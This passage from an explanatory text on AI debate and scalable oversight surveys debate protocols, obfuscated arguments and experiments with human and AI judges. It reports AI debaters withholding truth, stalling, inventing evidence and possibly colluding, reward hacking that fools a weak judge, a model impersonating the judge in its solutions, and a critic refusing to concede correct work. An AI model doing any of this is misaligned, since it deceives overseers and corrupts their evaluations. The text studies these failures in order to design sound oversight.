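Kovařík and Carey avoid cycles with what they call feature debate, in which the judge estimates a single number. They model the world as a long list of features, and the judge must estimate a quantity f that depends on them. The features and f all take values between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. Each answers with a number, and they then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They can't usefully lie about a feature, because the opponent could ask the judge to check it.

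The judge ends with an estimate, which is the average value of f across all the worlds that fit the revealed features. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater's payoff is:

payoff = |estimate − a₂| − |estimate − a₁|

The opponent gets the negative of this. For example, if the estimate is 0.7 and the answers are 0.6 and 0.3, the first debater gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If both debaters give the same answer, the payoff is zero whatever they reveal, so they have no reason to reveal anything useful.

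When the answers differ, one debater tries to push the estimate up and the other tries to push it down. The result can depend on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey calculate the final estimate for each order. If a coin toss decides the order, the optimal answers are exactly those between these two values. The debate can therefore be wrong by as much as the distance from the truth to the farther value. A wide interval is a warning sign, and it shows up as a large advantage for whoever speaks last.

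If f depends on at most N features, the interval shrinks to the true value. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so the opponent can't stop the judge from learning that value. This is no longer guaranteed if f depends on N + 1 features.

A parity question shows how badly this can go. Three random bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it's even. Each debater may reveal one bit. Suppose the bits are 1, 0 and 0, so the true answer is 1, and the debaters reveal the 1 and one of the 0s. The count is odd if the hidden bit is 0 and even if it's 1. Both are equally likely, so the judge's estimate stays at one half.

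The best answer is therefore one half, even though the true answer is 1. If Alice answers 1 and Bob answers one half, her payoff is |0.5 − 0.5| − |0.5 − 1| = −0.5, so she loses by answering truthfully. Both debaters know the true answer, but the rules reward them for withholding it. Answering one half could be mistaken for a justified admission of ignorance, because it is a fair summary of what the judge can learn from two bits.

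With only two bits, the debaters could settle the question by revealing one each. But a debater who answered one half can prevent this by revealing an irrelevant feature instead.

Other questions favour one side from the start. Suppose f is 1 only if ten features are all 1, and all ten are. The honest debater has to reveal all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any. Safety claims are often like this, since showing that a building is safe means showing that every part of it is.

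### Weighing pros and cons

Feature debate works much better when each argument is independent evidence for or against a claim, so that it multiplies the claim's odds by a fixed amount. The debaters present their strongest evidence, the order doesn't matter, and the only optimal answer is a probability.

That probability can still be wrong, because the judge doesn't hear the evidence the debaters had no time for. A short debate therefore undervalues a case that rests on many moderately good arguments. Suppose the odds start even. One side has three pieces of evidence, which multiply the odds by 4, 2 and 2, and the other has one, which halves them. If each side can present only one piece, the judge ends with odds of 4 ÷ 2 = 2 to 1, or 67%. All the evidence together gives 8 to 1, or 89%.

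A well-designed rule can recover some of this. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite aims each submit four historical examples, and the politician checks them. Both economists can always find four, so the politician learns nothing from the examples alone. But suppose one economist has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8. The politician can test for this difference by announcing in advance a preference for something irrelevant, such as countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify.

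Heckett and Conitzer also consider having the politician publish a random ranking of everything the economists could submit, then choose whoever submits the higher-ranked item. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, while one with 8 can form only 70, so the wrong side wins only about 0.2% of the time. No politician could publish a ranking of some 65 million sets, but the calculation shows how much a judge can learn about evidence that nobody presents. The rule assumes that every example counts equally and that productivity is what matters.

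A dishonest debater can also use up the time with distractions. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the question. At first, these cancel out and the judge ignores them. When the dishonest debater reveals that the problem is real, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing that the fix is real too. With enough such pairs, the honest debater never gets to the main argument. Some problems take several turns to answer, which makes stalling even easier. The payoffs are perfectly opposed here too, and they give the debater who would otherwise lose a reason to stall.

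### Letting the models agree

Some researchers think the contest itself is the problem. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove that opposed payoffs alone do not guarantee that the judge benefits. If the judge ignores the debaters, they have no reason to say anything informative, which makes the judge right to ignore them. Neither the judge nor any debater can then do better by changing only their own behaviour. The proof assumes that debaters can make any argument without penalty, so it is less worrying where the judge can check a claim directly. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that competitive debate has helped judges in other experiments.

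One study compared three ways for two language models to look for errors in another model's answers. When the two models competed, they often made overconfident claims or invented evidence, and four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. When they aimed for consensus, the stronger model sometimes gave up a correct view to agree with the weaker one. Only the third method, asking the models to add missing evidence and concede good points, scored higher on average than the better model alone.

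In Chen and colleagues' theory, collaborators receive a payoff for how much their messages reveal about the correct answer. Calculating that payoff requires already knowing the answer. In the experiments, the models instead followed instructions to be helpful.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) borrows from human mediation, where a mediator helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept the 620 cases where exactly one model in the pair was right. Each model then read the other's reasoning, listed every point where they disagreed, said which model had the stronger argument on each, and either kept its answer or switched. They repeated this until they agreed, for up to five turns. A weaker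 model then read their final positions and gave a verdict. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger model in each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Exactly one model was right each time, so a judge picking between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that, and disagreement resolution did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger model. Disagreement resolution did add something, though, because it still scored between about 60% and 77% on two of the three question sets after Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time.

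The judge contributed very little. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers it saw. Nearly all the errors must therefore have been agreement traps, Jiang and colleagues' term for cases where the model that was right gives way to the one that was wrong. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% when each argued separately. The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, who did about 3 points better with debate.

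Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and say that dishonest models would defeat both debate and disagreement resolution. But debate is supposed to work by giving dishonest models a reason to expose each other, and this experiment couldn't test that because the models in both conditions followed prompts, with no training or rewards. Kenton and colleagues trained their models with opposed payoffs, and in that experiment the opponent helped.

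Disagreement resolution would bring back the risk of collusion if developers used it for training and rewarded the models when the judge accepted their shared answer. Two models could then get the full reward by agreeing on any plausible answer, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would be unlikely to stop them. Rival researchers who run a study together are less tempted to collude, because other scientists can build their reputations by proving both of them wrong. A developer could try something similar by adding a third model that is rewarded only when it persuades the judge to overturn the agreement, but a weak judge would again have to decide between opposing arguments.

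## Can every argument be narrowed to a point the judge can check?

In the debate about primes, Bob could narrow the dispute to one false claim because he knew which half of each range Alice had miscounted. If he had known only that her total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half was miscounted at every step.

### A flaw that nobody can find

OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in 2020, in the same experiments with physics puzzles that led to cross-examination. Even with cross-examination, dishonest debaters could make an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument made of many plausible steps, at least one of them false, where neither debater knows which. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but couldn't tell which step to attack.

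*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a mathematical example. Alice says that a number is prime, although it is the product of two very large primes. Both players can quickly learn from a standard test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't give the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. Whichever interval he picks, she divides it again. The judge eventually checks a single number, almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, and declares Alice the winner.

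The OpenAI researchers also proposed a recipe for building such arguments on other subjects. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, because in logic "A implies F" counts as true whenever A is false. If Bob has no idea whether A is true, he can't tell which claim to attack. A slightly more elaborate version splits each claim in two again, so that exactly one of the four is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a claim chosen at random has a 99.9% chance of being true.

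The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then object that it must contain a mistake somewhere. After working through hundreds of physics problems, an honest debater may sense that an argument is suspicious, but that experience is hard to convey to a layperson. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

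The 2018 theorem did not reveal this problem because it assumes players have unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob could factor the number or check all 1,024 claims, so he would always know which claim to challenge. For real AI systems, building a misleading argument may take far less work than finding the mistake in it.

The researchers concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would reveal that it was wrong. The argument must be either short enough for the checks to find a single flaw or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. Researchers have since developed protocols for both kinds of argument.

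### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest player and the judge both need only a practical amount of computation. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, as in the circuit example.

Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because Bob can check all her steps with about as much work as she spent writing them. To show by trial division that a number with 600 digits has no factors, she would have to write out about 10^300 divisions. An honest Alice who wants to show that the number isn't prime can explain why the standard test works and then run it, and both are short enough to write down.

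If a complete argument has T steps and none of them involves chance, the honest player can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the honest player's work grows only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. This result covers any problem whose solution a person could check by reading a complete argument of polynomial length. Alice may have to find the solution as well as defend it. For example, if someone asked whether caffeine improves students' learning, she would write a research plan, justify each part and carry it out.

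The drawback is that the defending player has to write everything down. As *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out, a model defending a change to a large program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. In the 2018 design, it would only have to explain the part its opponent attacked. The players also have to predict accurately what people would say about each step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this.

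### Estimating odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, goes back to expanding one part of the argument at a time, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
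4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

Alice gains points when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction. Bob's score is the negative of hers. Before the last round, the scoring compares his estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its sub-claims imply. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the judge's verdict.

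Suppose Alice's argument has 100 sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low. If the judge checks it, she gains 0.01 points when it is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average, she gets 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She earns a small opening reward if Bob's first estimate favours her answer, so she does better with a correct answer that she can defend.

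But a dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob says the conclusion is false because exactly one sub-claim is false, and again gives each a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting any one of them.

An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed a useful reward only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors are related. The argument that needs all 100 sub-claims has ρ = 100, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one is false. If the conclusion needs only a majority, and two-thirds of the sub-claims are true, ρ is about 4. When Alice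 has only an unstable argument, she may lose even though both players know she is right. The designers accept this because nothing in the game distinguishes her argument from an obfuscated one.

The guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate in some ways. It holds on average over a set of questions instead of for each question, and it assumes that Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob then adapts to it. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method of constructing one requires the correct answers, so nobody could use it in practice. The bound on Bob's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step, and this factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims. A revision in July 2026 corrected a faulty definition of stability that an earlier version of the main theorem relied on.

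*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the protocol in plain language. In a discussion of it, Irving said that Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments he can't defend against. Beth Barnes, who led the 2020 experiments, admired the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because it excludes arguments that need every step to be correct. She also thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscating any claim doesn't work in general, and that her honest debaters could have won more often by using independent lines of evidence.

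Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough, how often such evidence exists, and whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell that they were independent.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to play this game on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Larger models checked the final claims. Training didn't make the arguments truthful. Alice learned to exploit weaknesses in Bob's estimates, or the two settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size isn't the only reason, but they also changed the game by training Bob to match the larger models' verdicts rather than to beat Alice. The experiment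 shows that the protocol is hard to implement, but it's weak evidence about what more capable models would do.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their main example, an AI system called Alice has written a social science paper. One claim in the paper is that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept that claim if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

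Alice says that 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking one she misdescribed.

If Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single error could reverse the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would have a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too fragile.

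| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest errors if her claim is false | Chance that one check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights across all sub-claims. With 66 supporting papers, reversing the conclusion takes 17 errors, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, for a sum of 66/17, or about 3.9. The other 33 papers get no weight, because finding that one of them supports Alice would only help her. This sensitivity equals ρ in the definition of stability.

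The rules set a maximum sensitivity, and Alice loses at once if her argument exceeds it. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the maximum is 4 and Alice's original claim was false, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false sub-claim.

A judge may be unable to assess a whole paper, so the debate may need several levels. Suppose each paper's soundness depends on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those depends on a majority of 99 more. If Alice is lying at the top, the final claim has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of being false. Running the debate about 190 times would then give a 95% chance of catching her, and the judge would check at most one claim per run. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims.

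Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. Playing honestly is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But Alice still needs a robust argument and must know whether its sub-claims are true. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, she is right under the agreed rule but loses unless she can find a better argument.

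### Why a cleverer protocol may not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask. Suppose Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her, and someone checks ten of them and finds no errors in her descriptions. The checker still can't tell whether she misdescribed one of the other 40, which would make her claim false.

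In general, if someone uses m human judgements to check an argument with d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at each level, some false version of the argument changes their chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a checker needs at least 58 judgements to be right 95% of the time. The protocol uses about 190, so it is within a small factor of the best possible.

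This holds even if Bob is honest, can see the whole breakdown of the argument and can talk freely with Alice. It is consistent with the result for doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks only one step, because the lower bound also counts Bob's judgements, and Bob first has to work out what people would say about all the other steps.

Doing better would require knowing something about how human judgements relate to each other. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt Shamir's single-player method to human judgement, because they would have to "read the code" behind that judgement. They leave open whether partial knowledge would be enough, or whether a protocol could make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

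### What this means for contested research

In the example of the 99 papers, everyone accepts in advance that the majority decides the answer. Researchers in a real dispute would probably object to that rule, because it gives a small survey as much weight as a large trial, leaves out unpublished studies, and counts twenty papers that share a dataset as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically and can give them different weights, but someone still has to decide which studies to include. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' plan for studying caffeine admits only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. A researcher who thinks shorter trials are informative could agree with Alice about every paper and still reject her conclusion. The two sides could debate the inclusion rule first, but they would then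 need to agree on how to settle that debate.

The protocol might suit the question of whether rent control lowers rents in the homes it covers, because there are many studies and the debaters could perhaps agree on which ones count. But there is no agreed rule for combining sixteen different effects, so the protocol doesn't suit the question of whether a city should adopt rent control. It doesn't suit judgements of research taste either. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Jacob Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. The debaters would have to argue about what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

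Other claims can be checked by a clear rule but depend on every step. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring Lean proofs for such claims, so that debaters argue only about the less exact ones. This works for mathematics but not for contracts, which can also fail because of one clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million.

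A single doubtful assumption adds little to a claim's sensitivity. Suppose the social science claim depends on a majority of the 99 papers and also on one particular dataset being genuine. The dataset gets a weight of 1, which raises the sensitivity only from about 3.9 to 4.9. Sensitivity is high when an error could be in any of many places, but here Bob knows where to look. A slightly higher limit on sensitivity would allow the argument, and about one debate in five would turn to the dataset.

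Narrowing an argument to one assumption helps only if someone can settle that assumption. A debater who blames rent control for rents rising faster in Santa Ana's controlled buildings than in newer, exempt ones has to assume that rents in the controlled buildings would otherwise have risen at the same rate as in the exempt ones. The debaters could quickly identify this as the crucial assumption, but the judge would still have no direct way to check it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

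### Using one model instead of two

Debate needs a second model that is about as capable as the first and has an incentive to expose the first's errors. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a judge could manage with a single untrusted model. Earlier work had proved that this doesn't work for some computations that rely on a black box, such as human judgment. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

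*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) narrows the gap between debate and single-model protocols. It proves that if the honest opponent in a debate needs only a practical amount of computation, a single-model protocol can provide the same guarantees. This is probably because the judge could then do the opponent's work, though a major reason for having an opponent is to spare the judge that work.

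Chen and colleagues therefore look for kinds of computation that a judge can check with little work. One is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction, ε, of the human answers change. The model lists the answers it relied on. If its result is false, more than that fraction of the list must be wrong, so the judge will probably find an error by checking about 1/ε answers at random. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

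If 66 of the 99 papers are listed as supporting the claim, it can be false only if at least 17 entries are wrong. A judge sampling from all 99 would need about six checks on average to find an error. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob needs about four, because he looks only at the papers that count in Alice's favour. Li and colleagues describe the robustness condition as a special case of low sensitivity, in which every answer gets the same weight. But Chen and colleagues also require the whole computation to be fixed at the start, whereas debaters can break down their claims as they go.

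The paper's introduction uses the example of checking a long legal contract, in which every passage has to be correct. This example fits the condition awkwardly, because random checks could easily miss a single bad clause.

Chen and colleagues also consider black boxes whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a judge who can make the model commit to one polynomial needs only one query to the black box. Li and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply here because the black box has a known structure. A database can be encoded in this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement follows such a pattern.

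The judge must also stop the model from changing its list of answers to suit the questions. Chen and colleagues use mathematical checksums to commit the model to its answers at the start. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) instead have the judge save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model never knows what else the judge has asked, as with the saved copies in cross-examination. This protocol also requires a robust computation and a model with no memory outside the saved state. The guarantee would fail for an AI agent that could leave itself a note in an outside file.

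Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations built from a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 experiment. The largest computation made about 67 million queries to the classifier, but the judge typically needed only about 76 to check the result. But the judge saved time only on computations with more than about seven million queries. It also had to process a full description of the computation first, though it could reuse that work for other inputs.

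*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops the robustness condition but requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. It also allows for mistakes by the person checking. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, treat human answers as correct by definition.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. If the schedule is faulty and the organiser checks one of its 20 requirements at random, the check has at least a 1/20 chance of exposing the fault. Guaranteeing a less than 5% chance of accepting a faulty schedule takes 59 random checks, which is more work than checking all 20 requirements once. Random checks save effort only when each has a better chance of exposing an error. In another example, five random checks of a matrix product meet the paper's targets, while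 multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort does not. This result depends on assumptions about how much effort each check takes.

Every extra check is another chance to reject a correct answer by mistake. If the organiser wrongly marks 1% of satisfied requirements as failed, a correct schedule has about a 55% chance of passing all 59 checks.

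## How often do judges pick the right winner?

The 1% error rate in that example is an assumption. To find out how often real judges err, researchers need a set of questions with an answer key that the judge can't see. They have two AI systems debate each question, ask the judge who won, and count how often the judge chose the right answer. They can measure accuracy this way only on questions that somebody has already settled. Nobody has an answer key for whether a city should adopt rent control, so the evidence of how well judges do on such questions is indirect, and its value depends on how closely the test questions resemble the unsettled ones.

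A judge may also score well for reasons that have nothing to do with debate. Researchers usually ask for the judge's answer before the debate, in case the judge already knows it. Many also run a comparison called consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In some versions, the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) warn in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this can make consultancy artificially weak, so debate looks better by comparison.

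After the 2018 game with handwritten digits, most early experiments used reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' answers to questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate did improve judges' answers when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team found that when no text was hidden, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered alone. The debaters in the successful experiments may have helped mainly by quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Debate may therefore help less in a policy dispute, where the judge can usually read the same studies as everyone else, given the time.

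### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For each subject, they wrote a true and a false general belief and ten pairs of specific statements. One false belief was that supersonic airliners never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the judges began with the false general belief.

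Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The experiment split 507 participants across five conditions, so each result comes from roughly a hundred people.

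The 16-point gain is real but less impressive than it looks. Guessing between two statements is right 50% of the time, so judges who merely came to doubt a wrong belief and then guessed would also have moved from 41% towards 50%. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it could not have gained this way. After the debate, judges still chose the wrong statement more than four times in ten.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges from two of the conditions, 61.3% were right after reading the debate. Among those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of judges were that confident. A developer could use debate only where the judge is this confident, but would then have to discard most of the verdicts.

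These questions are about obscure topics rather than contested ones. Few people have strong feelings about the history of supersonic airliners, so a false belief about it is probably easier to give up than one about immigration. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, debate improved the accuracy of mainstream judges by up to 15.2 points and that of sceptical judges by 4.7. The mainstream judges needed less correction but gained about three times as much, so the debates probably widened the accuracy gap between the two groups.

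Researchers can mark such claims true or false, even though people argue bitterly about them. A dispute over whether schools should have closed in 2020 includes many claims of this kind, but it also involves a trade-off between infections and lost schooling, which has no correct answer to check against. Debate might correct someone's beliefs about how the virus spreads without changing their view of the closures.

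### AI models as judges

Training a model through debate requires far more verdicts than people could supply. A single attempt at a long task can be millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and Kenton and colleagues call it hopelessly impractical to get fast human judgements of attempts that long. In practice, the judge will often be another AI model, usually a weaker one.

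Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges as well, with much less consistent results:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

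Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little. To make the comparison with people fairer, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, so reading both sides seems to have reinforced the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Both results are hard to interpret because the judge was told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its answer may only be following the first part of that instruction.

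Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. A judge who is nearly as good has little to learn from them, and one who is much worse can't assess their arguments. They call this tentative because they didn't directly vary the gap in ability.

Elasky and colleagues looked for a more exact condition. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed. Both models chose their own positions, and the judge could see the whole problem. For comparison, the proposer also argued for its solution with no critic. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly.

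| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic was added, and summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

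This is only a promising hypothesis, because it rests on five pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the condition as a minimum level of judge capability, although in the earlier paper the judge's raw ability didn't predict which pairings would benefit.

Elasky and colleagues also found that the rebuttals made no difference and that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. That makes sense for code, where a critique can settle the matter by pointing to one input that crashes the program. An opening critique of rent control is rarely as decisive, and most of the argument is about whether the critique is any good. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to tasks that a program can't check.

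### Training debaters against a judge

In all of these experiments, the debaters followed instructions. But debaters trained with a judge's verdicts as the reward gradually learn what that judge rewards, including its mistakes. Winning by exploiting those mistakes instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

An ordinary mistake can fool a judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems without debate, using an AI judge's approval as the reward. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

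Before training, 33% of the answers from Wang's smallest model were correct. After training against a weak judge, only 9% were correct, yet the judge accepted almost all of the model's answers. Against a stronger judge, the model's accuracy stayed at 33% while the share of answers accepted rose from 47% to 58%. Across twelve combinations of model and judge, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less by the end of training. Wang couldn't establish whether this depended on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and model.

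Debate is supposed to help the judge by having a second debater challenge the first. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate reading comprehension questions about a text the judge couldn't see, and judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to be persuasive brought no such gain.

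In the most thorough test so far, by Kenton and colleagues, a model called Bob criticised the mathematics solutions of a model called Alice before a weaker judge voted on them. Alice and Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between Alice's peak accuracy when trained alone and its peak accuracy when trained with verifiable rewards.

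The transcripts show that without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice didn't learn this impersonation, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

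Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more when the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely conceded anything. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, quibbled over the wording of problems, and used bold type and capital letters to announce a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Without the word limits described earlier, accuracy fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the designer restricts the players.

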